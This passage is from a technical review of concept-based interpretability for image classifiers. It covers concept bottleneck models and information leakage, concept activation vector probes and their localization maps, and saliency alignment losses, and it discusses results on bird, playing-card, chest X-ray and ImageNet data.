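To find out how this extra information enters the concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models from one template. The main image network, or backbone, computes features at each position $(u,v)$ of the image. A small extra layer for each concept, called its head, turns these features into a vector $z_i(u,v)$, and the model compares this vector with a learned vector $p_i$ that stands for the concept. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

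$$s_i(x) = \max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\,p_i\big).$$

They then froze the scores and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from them. Since the probe receives nothing else, its accuracy measures how much information about the species the concept scores carry. These are the results with class-level labels:

| Backbone | Heads | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
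|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (whole image) | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 (33-pixel patches) | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 (17-pixel patches) | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 (9-pixel patches) | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 65% |
| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 21% |
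| BagNet-33 | Separate | Joint with species | 70.6% | 55% |

The receptive field had the largest effect. Restricting the backbone to 33-pixel patches reduced the species accuracy recoverable from the scores by 29 points, but reduced concept accuracy by only about 5. The ResNet50 scores must therefore have contained much information from outside any one patch. Further reductions are harder to interpret. A 9-pixel patch is too small to show a wing pattern or bill shape, so part of the fall from 43% to 16% is a loss of legitimate evidence.

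Locality may harm concept prediction less than these accuracy figures suggest. With instance-level labels, the BagNet-33 model was less accurate on concepts than the CBM and CEM (75% against 80%) but better at ranking images. Its AUC, the chance that a photograph with a concept scores higher than one without it, was 70%, compared with 64% for the CBM and 67% for the CEM. Guessing gives 50%. However, the BagNet-33 model had the advantage of images cropped to the bird.

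Saralajew and colleagues had suspected that a head shared by all the concepts would spread species information among them. In the sweep, sharing instead reduced both kinds of accuracy. They attribute this to the cosine score, because a single vector can't point towards both "striped wing" and "blue wing" unless the vectors for those two concepts are close together. This result may not carry over to ordinary CBMs, which share one set of features but don't score them this way.

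Joint training with the species label raised recoverable species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Even with small patches and separate heads, the species loss made the scores less faithful to the concepts they are supposed to represent.

The last suspect was the length of the feature vector. An ordinary CBM computes a concept score as

$$s_i(x) = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert\cos\theta_i,$$

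where $g(x)$ here stands for the shared features, $w_i$ for the concept's weights and $\theta_i$ for the angle between them. A longer feature vector can therefore push up many scores at once. In a separate test on a standard CBM, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. Fixing both lengths barely changed concept accuracy (83% to 82%), but species accuracy fell from 40% to 3%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the length carries species information. The sweep gives some reason to doubt that it carries most of it, because the ResNet50 with a shared head also used cosine scores, and a probe still recovered 65% from them.

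They consider BagNet-33's 43% close to the 37.5% that the true concepts support. But the 37.5% comes from instance-level labels, and when they trained the same model on those labels, its scores supported only 25%. They also caution that the sweep doesn't cover every combination of settings and that replacing the backbone changes more than the receptive field. The sweep identifies the main routes for species information but not each one's exact share.

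### The head stands in for the rest of the bird

Restricting a concept score to one small patch doesn't ensure that the patch is on the right body part. This is easy to check in BagNet-33, because the patch behind each score is known exactly. Saralajew and colleagues counted a hit if the centre of the patch lay within 0.15 image widths of the right keypoint. They tested only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, and only when the body part was visible.

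| Body part | Hit rate, class-level labels | Hit rate, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The circle that counts as a hit covers about 7% of the image, so patches placed at random would hit about 7% of the time. Under class-level labels, patches for tail and leg concepts hit less often than that. Most patches for wing, body and tail concepts lay on the head, which Saralajew and colleagues attribute to how well the head identifies the species. All 112 labels follow from the species, so the best evidence for the species is also the best evidence for "striped tail". The high hit rate of 0.80 for head concepts doesn't show good grounding either, because a model that always used the head would reach it without distinguishing any concepts.

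Instance-level labels moved many of the patches to the right part, but the improvement was smaller on a stricter test. The test used pairs of concepts that share a description but differ in the body part, and checked whether the patch was closer to its own part than to the other one. It was closer in 51.9% of cases with class-level labels and 56.9% with instance-level labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

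### Blurred parts and bypassed scores

Patches can't be traced this way in a CEM because its features draw on the whole image. To compare the two kinds of model, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and recorded how far the concept's score fell. The average drop was 0.437 in the BagNet-33 model, which was trained on class-level labels, and 0.034 in the CEM. These figures aren't directly comparable because the BagNet-33 scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1.

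Blurring an unrelated part gives each model its own baseline, which avoids the difference in scale. This control lowered BagNet-33's scores by 0.284, and blurring the right part had about 1.5 times that effect. For the CEM, the control lowered scores by 0.031, and the ratio was only 1.1. BagNet-33 is more selective, but much of its average drop comes from head concepts. Blurring the head lowered their scores by 0.755, while blurring the relevant part for other concepts lowered scores by 0.135.

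A blur leaves most of the colour in place, which could explain why the CEM's concept scores hardly moved. But the same blurs changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so most of the network's response to them bypassed the concept scores that a user sees.

The audit measured this bypass directly by comparing a model's species accuracy with that of a probe trained on its concept scores. The CEM was 7 percentage points more accurate than the probe with class-level labels (76.9% against 69.7%) and 15 points more accurate with instance-level labels (67.5% against 52.2%). When the probe was given the CEM's internal concept vectors instead, it almost matched the CEM's accuracy with class-level labels and slightly exceeded it with instance-level labels. The vectors therefore contained the information missing from the scores, as we expected from the extra term in the CEM's gradient.

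For the standard CBM, the gap was 4 points with class-level labels and 1 with instance-level labels. But a standard CBM predicts the species from the concept scores alone, so there should be no bypass to measure. As Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge, the gap may arise because the CBM's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterward. An error of this size could account for half of the CEM's 7 points. Comparing the two CEM probes avoids this problem because both were fitted in the same way. The difference between them, which measures the information the scores leave out, is 5 points with class-level labels and 16 with instance-level labels.

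Rounding scores to yes or no is a common way to stop them from carrying hidden information. Under class-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, because the pattern of yes and no answers already identifies the species. The probe on the CEM's rounded scores reached 69.5%, compared with 69.7% before rounding. With instance-level labels, rounding caused a 13-point drop.

### Do better labels remove the fault?

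In the audit, labelling each image individually improved localisation but did not fully correct it, possibly in part because the bird annotations are noisy. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) created images in which every label is correct and every labelled concept is visible. Each image shows three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the three-card poker hand they form, such as a pair or a flush.

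The dataset has three versions, each with 10,000 images. In the first, the cards are drawn at random from the full deck of 52. In the second, all types of hand are equally common, so some cards appear together more often than others. The third imitates class-level labels by allowing only one fixed set of three cards for each of six hands, so only 11 different cards appear. The CBMs identified the cards with more than 99.9% accuracy in all three versions.

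In the LRP saliency maps for the first two versions, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts lay on the correct card, although the network was not told where the cards were. An ordinary network without concept training put 30% to 40% there, about the one third expected if all three cards were equally relevant. In the class-level version, the share was low for most concepts. A standard CBM trained on perfectly accurate labels can therefore still produce maps that highlight the wrong card if the concepts occur in too few combinations.

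Furby and colleagues found that the four of clubs and the four of spades had good maps even in the class-level version. Each occurs in two hands that have no other card in common, so the labels encourage the network to detect the card itself. However, the same is true of the three of hearts and the four of diamonds, which weren't among the cards with a high share. Putting a concept in a second combination helps but isn't always enough, because with only six possible hands, a network can still recognise the whole hand and infer each card from it.

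Their other test used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. The instance-level version kept all the images and used 13 findings as concepts. For the class-level versions, Furby and colleagues kept only images with the most common combination of three, four or five findings. Models trained on the class-level versions gave nearly the same map for every finding. The instance-level maps differed, but even for the findings with the best results, slightly less than 40% of the positive relevance lay inside the areas radiologists outlined.

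The X-ray results are weaker evidence than the card results. The class-level versions had far fewer images (636 for the five-finding version, out of more than 200,000), so training set size could explain part of the difference. The class-level models also did better on some findings, such as lung opacity. Furby and colleagues suggest that maps which all highlight the same area will score well on whichever finding is there.

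They conclude that accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts matter more than whether the labels are class-level or instance-level. This fits the audit, where instance-level labels helped only partly because they were noisy and the photographs showed only combinations found in real birds. It also fits Raman and colleagues' finding that scores became more consistent when the training images covered more combinations.

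### Depth or receptive field?

Raman and colleagues attributed the high locality leakage of their deepest networks to depth, not to the receptive field. The audit's results seem to conflict with this, because reducing the receptive field had the largest effect.

But the two experiments measure different things, and a network can do badly on either measure and well on the other. Raman and colleagues measured locality leakage, the largest change in a concept score that an attacker can cause by altering pixels outside the concept region. The audit measured how much information about the species the concept scores contain on ordinary photographs.

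In the synthetic images, for example, the shapes are independent, so the score for one shape carried little information about the others. This impurity was between 0.05 and 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, for networks of every depth. An attacker could still completely overturn the shape scores of the deepest networks.

BagNet-33 may well be the opposite case. Its scores carry far less species information than ResNet50's, but each score is the best match anywhere in the image. An attacker could raise the score for "red wing" by painting a suitable patch into the background, so its locality leakage might be high, though no one has measured it.

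The comparisons also differ in what they held fixed. Raman and colleagues fixed the receptive field of the convolutional layers, but a network that gives one score for the whole image then has to combine positions, so its score can depend on all of them. The audit never varied depth alone, and the effect of depth on locality leakage didn't extend to fully connected networks.

For a bird model, the receptive field probably matters more than depth, because bird photographs contain many clues to the species that a wide receptive field can pick up. Depth matters more if someone might tamper with the image.

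### Can leakage be harmless?

So far, information in a concept score that doesn't come from the concept has counted as a fault. Researchers call this information leakage, which is separate from the locality leakage of Raman and colleagues. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds. The model's version of a concept can contain more information than the true concept does about the class (concepts-task leakage) or about other concepts (interconcept leakage). They found both in CEMs and describe concepts-task leakage as present by design.

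Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) defends leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, starting from the problem of incomplete concept sets. If no one has labelled "scales", a model that may use only the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Formally, a concept set $C$ is incomplete when $I(Y;X\mid C)>0$, which means that the image $X$ still reveals something about the class $Y$ to someone who already knows $C$. An accurate model has to get this information from outside the labelled concepts.

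Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes a definition of benign leakage. Split the model's representation of concept $i$ into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. Write $R$ for all the remainders together, and $\hat{C}_{-i}$ and $C_{-i}$ for the represented and true concepts other than $i$. Leakage is benign if

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

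The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders to supply what the concepts lack. The second, localization, requires concept $i$'s contribution to the class to be in the part that a user can correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss to encourage both sufficiency and localization. It replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values, leaves the remainders unchanged, and penalises errors in the predicted class. Because the true concepts are already supplied, duplicating them in the remainders doesn't reduce this loss. A proof links the loss to sufficiency, but it assumes that correcting the concepts doesn't change the remainders. The claim that this training also produces localization is a hypothesis, based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

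The experiments use only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A strict CBM with independent training reached 47.6% species accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled values alongside the concept scores reached 73.3% with the new loss. Its concept scores were about as good as the strict CBM's (AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%), and its species accuracy rose further when users corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 for two strict CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the new loss, only 2.0 matched.

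Critics of leakage argue that correcting a concept may have unpredictable effects if its representation also holds other information. The results only partly support this. Some leaky models hardly improved under correction when they had just 22 concepts, but training with the new loss made them respond to corrections. Leakage therefore doesn't rule out useful corrections, provided that training prepares the model for them.

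Another objection is that users can't reconstruct a decision if they see only part of what went into it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a strict CBM. Its concept scores completely determine the predicted species, right or wrong, so an incomplete concept set reduces only its accuracy. In the hybrid model, the user sees 22 of the 522 values that determine the species. People who mainly want accuracy and the ability to make corrections may accept this, but those who need a full account of the decision can't.

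The critics also fear that leakage encourages shortcuts, such as relying on a background that happens to appear with a species. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't try to refute this concern and considers it legitimate, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. Shortcuts are the central issue for saliency maps. "Localization" in the definition refers to a position in the model's internal vector, not in the image. A hybrid model could infer every wing concept from the head and still pass all of these tests, because none of them checks which pixels a score depends on.

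Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless, and ask only that researchers find its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. They count CUB as a dataset with an incomplete concept set, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga calls the full set of 112 concepts complete. The difference comes from the labels. With class-level labels, the set is complete by construction because every species has its own list of concepts. With instance-level labels, the same 112 concepts identify the species only 37.5% of the time. A model trained on class-level labels can therefore appear to need no leakage, even though what is visible in the photographs would not support its scores.

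## Does the same problem arise when concepts are read out of a finished network?

The same problem can arise through the probe, a small classifier that has to be fitted to the network's internal features to find a concept such as "red wing". The network itself was trained without concept labels, so they can't have taught it to infer a red wing from the species. But the probe learns from labelled images and can pick up the same kind of shortcut as a CBM. In one experiment, probes trained without any images of their concept detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

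### From a probe to a concept map

In this experiment from *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted CAVs to a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as "car", "building" and "horse", and their images came with an outline of each object.

The layer outputs $C$ feature maps for each image, on a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells. Write $z_{chw}$ for the value of channel $c$ in cell $(h,w)$. Logistic regression on 50 images with the object and 50 without it gives the CAV $v$, scaled to length 1, and a constant $b$. The probe classifies an image as containing the object when the score $v\cdot z+b$ is positive.

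Each image yields far more numbers than there are training images, and logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Many directions can separate them perfectly, so the labels don't determine a single one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that two common training algorithms produced clearly different weights.

Since the score is a sum over channels and cells, it divides exactly among the cells:

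$$\phi_{hw} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{chw}\,z_{chw}, \qquad \sum_{h,w}\phi_{hw} = v\cdot z + b.$$

Suppose a grid has four cells whose weighted sums are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and $b$ is −2. Each cell receives a quarter of $b$, so the map's values are 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and they add up to the score, 2. To display the map, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the image, smooth it and discard the negative values. They call the result a concept localization map. The map that Aysel and colleagues used for post-hoc CBMs has nearly the same form, but with one weight per channel and no constant.

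### Probes that never saw their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built a deliberately bad probe for "horse". They first trained an ordinary probe and ran it on images without horses until it had wrongly detected a horse in 50 of them. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from other images without horses. None of its training images contained a horse, so it could learn only what the false positives had in common. The false positives for "building" suggested that the sky mattered, those for "car" showed roads and buildings, and those for "dog" showed other animals.

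The second kind of probe, trained without examples of the concept, averaged 74% accuracy, and the ordinary kind averaged 81% on the same test images. Half of those images contained the concept, so guessing would give 50%. The second kind's advantage over chance was therefore about three quarters as large as the ordinary kind's. This makes high accuracy poor evidence that a CAV represents the concept it is named after.

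Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary probes rely heavily on the same cues. The cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept averaged 0.62, while the most similar pair of different concepts, "countertop" and "toilet", reached only 0.54. But some of this similarity comes from how the second probe's training images were selected. The ordinary probe had given every false alarm a positive score and every negative training image a negative score, so its own CAV would have solved the second probe's task perfectly. The false alarms may also share real features of the concept, as a cow shares four legs with a horse.

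They also tried to clean an ordinary CAV $v_{\text{clf}}$ by subtracting the part that it shares with the false-alarm CAV $v_{\text{fp}}$:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v_{\text{clf}} - (v_{\text{fp}}\cdot v_{\text{clf}})\,v_{\text{fp}}.$$

After the subtraction, roads and vegetation became much fainter in images generated to match the "car" CAV. The subtraction would also remove any real car features that the two directions share.

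Related concepts can merge in the same way. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties occur almost only on men. The beard and necktie CAVs pointed in nearly the same direction, and moving an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls such CAVs entangled. It defines one concept's CAV as entangled with a second concept if every image with the second concept scores higher on that CAV than every image without the second concept.

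### Better probes and stricter tests

The localization maps from ordinary probes were often bright on the wheels and the road for "car", and in an upper corner for "building". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the "building" probe uses sky in that corner to distinguish outdoor photographs from indoor ones.

A probe with separate weights for every cell can easily learn such a pattern. Nicolson and colleagues showed that the location of a concept in the example images can become part of the CAV, so that a CAV for "striped" represents "striped on the left". Spatial pooling prevents this by summing each feature map over the grid before fitting the probe, which leaves one weight per channel. Pooling made the bright corner in the building maps much less common but didn't eliminate it.

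Another option is to train the probe on the objects' outlines. Each cell, rather than each image, is labeled by whether it lies on the object, and the probe learns to match $\phi_{hw}$ to that label. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared this with ordinary probes, with two combinations of the two kinds of probe, and with the difference of means, which subtracts the average features of the negative images from those of the positive ones.

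They used three classes of metric. Hard accuracy is the accuracy after the background of each test image has been replaced with a random scene that doesn't contain the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the positive values in the map that falls on the object. Augmentation robustness measures how little the CAV's score reacts when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or changes the background. If $\Delta z_i$ is the resulting change in the features of image $i$, the robustness is

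$$R = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z_i|}{\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert}.$$

The arrows in the table lead from the result without pooling to the result with it.

| Probe | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 → 84.8 | 55.1 → 57.1 | 0.161 → 0.186 | 0.938 → 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 80.4 → 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.9 | 0.143 → 0.155 | 0.908 → 0.913 |
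| Outline-trained | 63.3 → 72.8 | 59.0 → 60.7 | 0.231 → 0.225 | 0.990 → 0.993 |
| Average of ordinary and outline-trained | 83.1 → 84.8 | 57.1 → 58.6 | 0.193 → 0.205 | 0.957 → 0.968 |
| Trained on both tasks at once | 81.5 → 82.1 | 54.4 → 54.7 | 0.147 → 0.152 | 0.961 → 0.956 |

The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55% with new backgrounds, 5 points above guessing. The outline-trained probes had the best hard accuracy but did worst on normal images. Averaging the ordinary and outline-trained CAVs kept the ordinary probe's accuracy on normal images and gained some of the outline-trained probe's hard accuracy. Pooling raised both kinds of accuracy for every probe, and it raised the segmentation score for all but the outline-trained one.

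Even the best probe placed less than a quarter of its positive evidence on the object, a figure that is hard to judge without a random baseline. The robustness values are also less impressive than they look, because a CAV chosen at random would score close to 1. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular.

More training images helped the ordinary and outline-trained probes but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horse photos show a pasture, one horse on a beach barely moves the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to include it.

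The probes did partly capture their concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved the features a little in the "dog" direction and checked how the network's class probabilities changed. The probabilities of dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. But in several late layers, dog breeds barely differed from other classes. Because probes usually become more accurate in later layers, choosing the layer by accuracy could produce a worse CAV.

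### Where the concept is, and how much it counts

A localization map explains the probe's score, but not the concept's effect on the class. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes separately where the concept appears and how much it contributes to the class.

For the location, they take the difference of means, average it over the grid to get one weight $p_i$ per channel, and apply these weights to the feature maps $F_i$ of a new image:

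$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big).$$

They then rescale the map so that 0 is the typical activation in random images and 1 is the typical activation in the concept examples. The rescaled map $\hat{M}$ is the same for every class.

For the contribution to class $k$, they apply integrated gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, starting from maps that are all zero. They keep the positive values and scale them so that they add up to at most 1. With $G_i^k$ as the scaled values for channel $i$, and $\hat{p}_i$ as the channel weights without negative values and with a maximum of 1, the concept attribution is

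$$a^k = \sum_{h,w} \hat{M}_{hw}\sum_i \hat{p}_i\,G^k_{i,hw}.$$

Evidence for the class therefore counts towards a concept only if it lies in channels associated with the concept and in cells where the map is bright. A network mistook an ox in one photograph for a dalmatian, and the attribution of "spotted" was more than half of the dalmatian score. The method can also give "dimples" and "spherical" different attributions for a golf ball, although their maps cover the same pixels.

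The attributions of several concepts need not add up to the prediction, because the formula doesn't divide the evidence between them. Suppose one channel in one cell carries 0.8 of the evidence for "taxi", and both "car" and "wheel" give that channel full weight there. Each concept then receives 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Evidence that belongs to no tested concept is left out of every attribution. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether a list of concepts is complete. The decomposition by Vielhaben and colleagues can show this because it includes a remainder.

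To check the attributions against a known answer, De Santis and colleagues trained networks on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, some of which included a coloured square with the first letter of the object's name. They then tested the networks on images with the wrong letter. The more a network relied on the letters, the more errors it made, and the attributions of the letters and objects mostly followed this pattern. The sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues, which counts only whether a class score rises or falls along the CAV, gave high scores to both letters and objects in the networks trained with letters.

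The network trained only on lettered images had hardly learned "Z". It classified any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not a "Z" was present. The concept maps fit this behaviour. Their average overlap with the letter, measured by a threshold-free version of IoU, was 0.43 for "C", 0.45 for "T" and zero for "Z".

The test also shows how much the rescaling matters. On images without a "C", the "C" maps had an average brightness of 0.003. When De Santis and colleagues instead rescaled each map by its own minimum and maximum, the average rose to 0.44, so the maps highlighted a concept that wasn't there.

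For larger networks, where no one knows the right answer, they removed the concept's direction from the features and measured the effect on the class score. In each cell, they subtracted the part of the feature vector that pointed along the CAV more strongly than in random images. On a ResNet-50, restoring this part in steps raised the class score by an average of 4.23 for the concepts with the highest attribution, 0.49 for the second-ranked and 0.02 for the third. This supports the ranking but doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly, because a "necktie" direction that also contains beards could pass just as easily.

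### Cleaner examples for cleaner directions

A CAV made from whole photographs also encodes whatever else the photographs show. Elisha and colleagues try to prevent this in ConEx by first isolating the concept in each image. GPT-4o lists attributes for every class, and a segmentation model outlines the ones it finds in the images. ConEx keeps an attribute only if it occurs in at least 15% of the class's images and covers at least a set share of the object. On CUB, this left 348 concepts.

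ConEx sends the outline through the network together with the image, and at every layer keeps only activations that derive from pixels inside it. Painting everything outside the outline black would create artificial edges that the network also reacts to. Before the first layer, ConEx fills a narrow border around the outline with the average of neighbouring pixels. The CAV is the difference of means between 100 segments with the concept and 100 segments with other concepts. ConEx uses these CAVs to produce concept maps, which it weights and adds up into its saliency map.

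Elisha and colleagues propose two metrics for the CAVs themselves. Vector-Concept Match (VCM) is the average cosine similarity between the CAV and the features of new segments that contain the concept. Concept-Class Match (CCM) is the average cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient of the class score, apparently multiplied by 100. They compared ConEx with three methods that find concepts automatically: ACE, by Ghorbani and colleagues, ICE, which factorises the feature maps, and MCD, by Vielhaben and colleagues. The last two columns come from a test that reveals or hides concepts in order of importance. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

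| Method | VCM | CCM | Revealing concepts (higher is better) | Hiding concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.53 | 23.04 | 44.89 | 10.82 |
| ICE | 0.49 | 21.38 | 43.74 | 11.28 |
| MCD | 0.56 | 20.22 | 48.16 | 9.56 |
| ConEx | 0.68 | 28.01 | 51.20 | 8.74 |

When ConEx used whole images instead of segments, VCM fell from 0.68 to 0.59 and CCM from 27.83 to 24.68, averaged over three networks. In a study with 58 people, participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD.

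The final saliency maps also did better than ordinary ones when Elisha and colleagues revealed or hid pixels in order of importance. On CUB with a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.47 for revealing (higher is better) and 8.19 for hiding (lower is better), compared with 58.13 and 9.21 for the best rival and 55.73 and 12.63 for Grad-CAM. With CAVs made as in Visual-TCAV, the revealing score on ImageNet fell from 59.21 to 56.98 and the hiding score rose from 8.34 to 10.61, so the cleaner CAVs seem to account for part of the advantage.

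Neither metric shows that a CAV is specific to its concept. VCM uses only segments that contain the concept, so a direction shared by all bird parts could score well for both "red wing" and "black beak". CCM could even give a higher score to a CAV that mixes in other features. If the head identifies the species best, a "red wing" CAV that also encodes head features may lie closer to the class gradient than one that encodes only the red wing.

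Both Visual-TCAV and ConEx make maps only for convolutional networks, because transformers mix evidence from all positions.

### A faulty probe or a faulty network?

If a map for "red wing" highlights the head, the network may represent red wings well while the probe points in the wrong direction. An identical map can also result if the network never separated the wing from the head, in which case no direction is right.

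Two hypothetical networks, A and B, recognise red-winged blackbirds. A has one channel that responds to the species' head and another that responds to red wings, while B has a single channel that responds to both. The head and wing appear together in ordinary photographs, so a difference-of-means probe gives all three channels the same weight. The "red wing" map is therefore equally bright on the head and the wing in both networks.

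The networks differ on images in which the head and the wing come apart:

| Channel responses | Red wing, head of another species | Blackbird's head, brown wing |
|---|---|---|
| Network A (head, wing) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Network B (single channel) | 1 | 1 |

The original probes fail on these images in both networks. A new probe trained on such images can succeed in network A without using the head channel, but in network B every pooled probe gives the two images the same score. To tell these cases apart, one can retrain the probe on images in which the concept varies independently of whatever usually appears with it, then measure its accuracy on new images of the same kind. If the new probe succeeds, the old probe caused the failure. The generated bird images of Bader and colleagues, each with one attribute replaced, could be used for this test.

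*ICON decomposition* lists several remedies, including subtracting one CAV from another. Subtraction works only for network A, because in network B the directions for head and wing are the same and subtracting one from the other leaves nothing.

A probe with many weights may learn the task by itself, so its success needs to be compared with a control. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of a program that plays the board game Hex, reports how much better a probe does on a concept than on a random control task. It also helps to test each probe on all the other concepts, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does for text concepts such as sentiment. If the network represents the concepts independently, a probe should do well on its own concept and no better than chance on unrelated ones.

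If a probe fails to find a concept, that result applies only to the layer and kind of probe tested. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently, and recommend testing several layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept activation regions may still detect a concept that no single direction captures.

Nicolson and colleagues also distinguish between a network representing a concept and using it to make a prediction. Retraining the probe addresses only whether the network represents the concept. To test whether the network uses it, one can remove the concept's direction from the features, as De Santis and colleagues did, but only after establishing that the direction corresponds to the concept it is named after.

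The published results point to both faults. In *Probing the Probes*, training probes on outlines raised hard accuracy by 4 points without any change to the network, so at least that part of the error came from the ordinary probe. But no probe exceeded 61%. The network may mix objects with their surroundings, or the pasted backgrounds may have confused it. Checking whether the network still classifies the same altered images correctly would help separate these explanations. In the experiment with lettered squares, the blank "Z" map is consistent with a fault in the network, because the network's predictions also ignored the letter.

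## How do alignment losses work, and what do they achieve?

An alignment loss adds a penalty during training when a saliency map, or a set of concept scores, differs from a chosen target. These losses usually move the maps towards their targets. They can also make a concept score depend more on the correct part of the image, but this effect is limited. In a test on bird images, blanking out the correct part lowered the concept score by only about a fifth.

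### Penalising gradients outside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained ordinary classifiers to ignore inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. Their mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. With $y_{nk}$ as the true label for class $k$, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ as the predicted probability and $\theta$ as the network's weights, the loss is

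$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the last is ordinary weight decay. The middle term is new and penalizes gradients at marked pixels. For example, if two marked pixels have gradients of 0.02 and 0.01, the squared gradients add up to 0.0005. With $\lambda_1 = 1000$, the value in most of the experiments, the term adds 0.5 to the loss.

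The penalty shrinks gradients for irrelevant inputs but doesn't enlarge them for relevant ones. Ross and colleagues point out that even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary, and that no one knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

They also found that penalising the gradients of log probabilities worked better than penalising the gradients of probabilities. One possible explanation is that the gradient of a probability shrinks as predictions become confident. With two classes and $p=\sigma(z)$, this gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so training could reduce the penalty by making the network more confident while it still uses the marked pixels. The gradient of the summed log probabilities instead contains $1-2p$, which is zero only at $p=0.5$ and approaches −1 as $p$ approaches 1.

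Ross and colleagues made 5-by-5-pixel images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the penalty applied to the corners, the network switched to the top row, though for a wide range of settings it used a mixture of both rules. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images (5% of the dataset), or only 50 if every training batch included annotated images.

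Another test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The unpenalised network got 99.6% of training images right but 55% of test images, compared with 96% on test images without squares. Ross and colleagues report that penalising the gradient on the square overcame the problem. This is stronger evidence than a better-looking map, because a network that still relied on the square would do poorly on the test images.

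If no one knows which inputs are irrelevant, the method can look for alternative rules. It trains a network, marks the pixels where the gradient is largest, and trains another network that has to avoid them. On the small coloured images, this found the top-row rule without any annotation. A third network, prevented from using either rule, did no better than guessing.

Alignment losses depend on the assumption that the explanation describes the network's behaviour, so that changing one changes the other. Training against guided backpropagation would make little sense, because its maps barely depend on the weights.

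### From classes to concepts

A mask for the class is of little help with concept scores. It would normally exclude the background and leave the whole bird available, so a "red wing" score could still come from the head. The class gradient can also be small at the head because several concepts cancel there. A penalty for concepts therefore needs a separate mask $A^{(j)}$ for each concept $j$, equal to 1 everywhere outside that concept's region:

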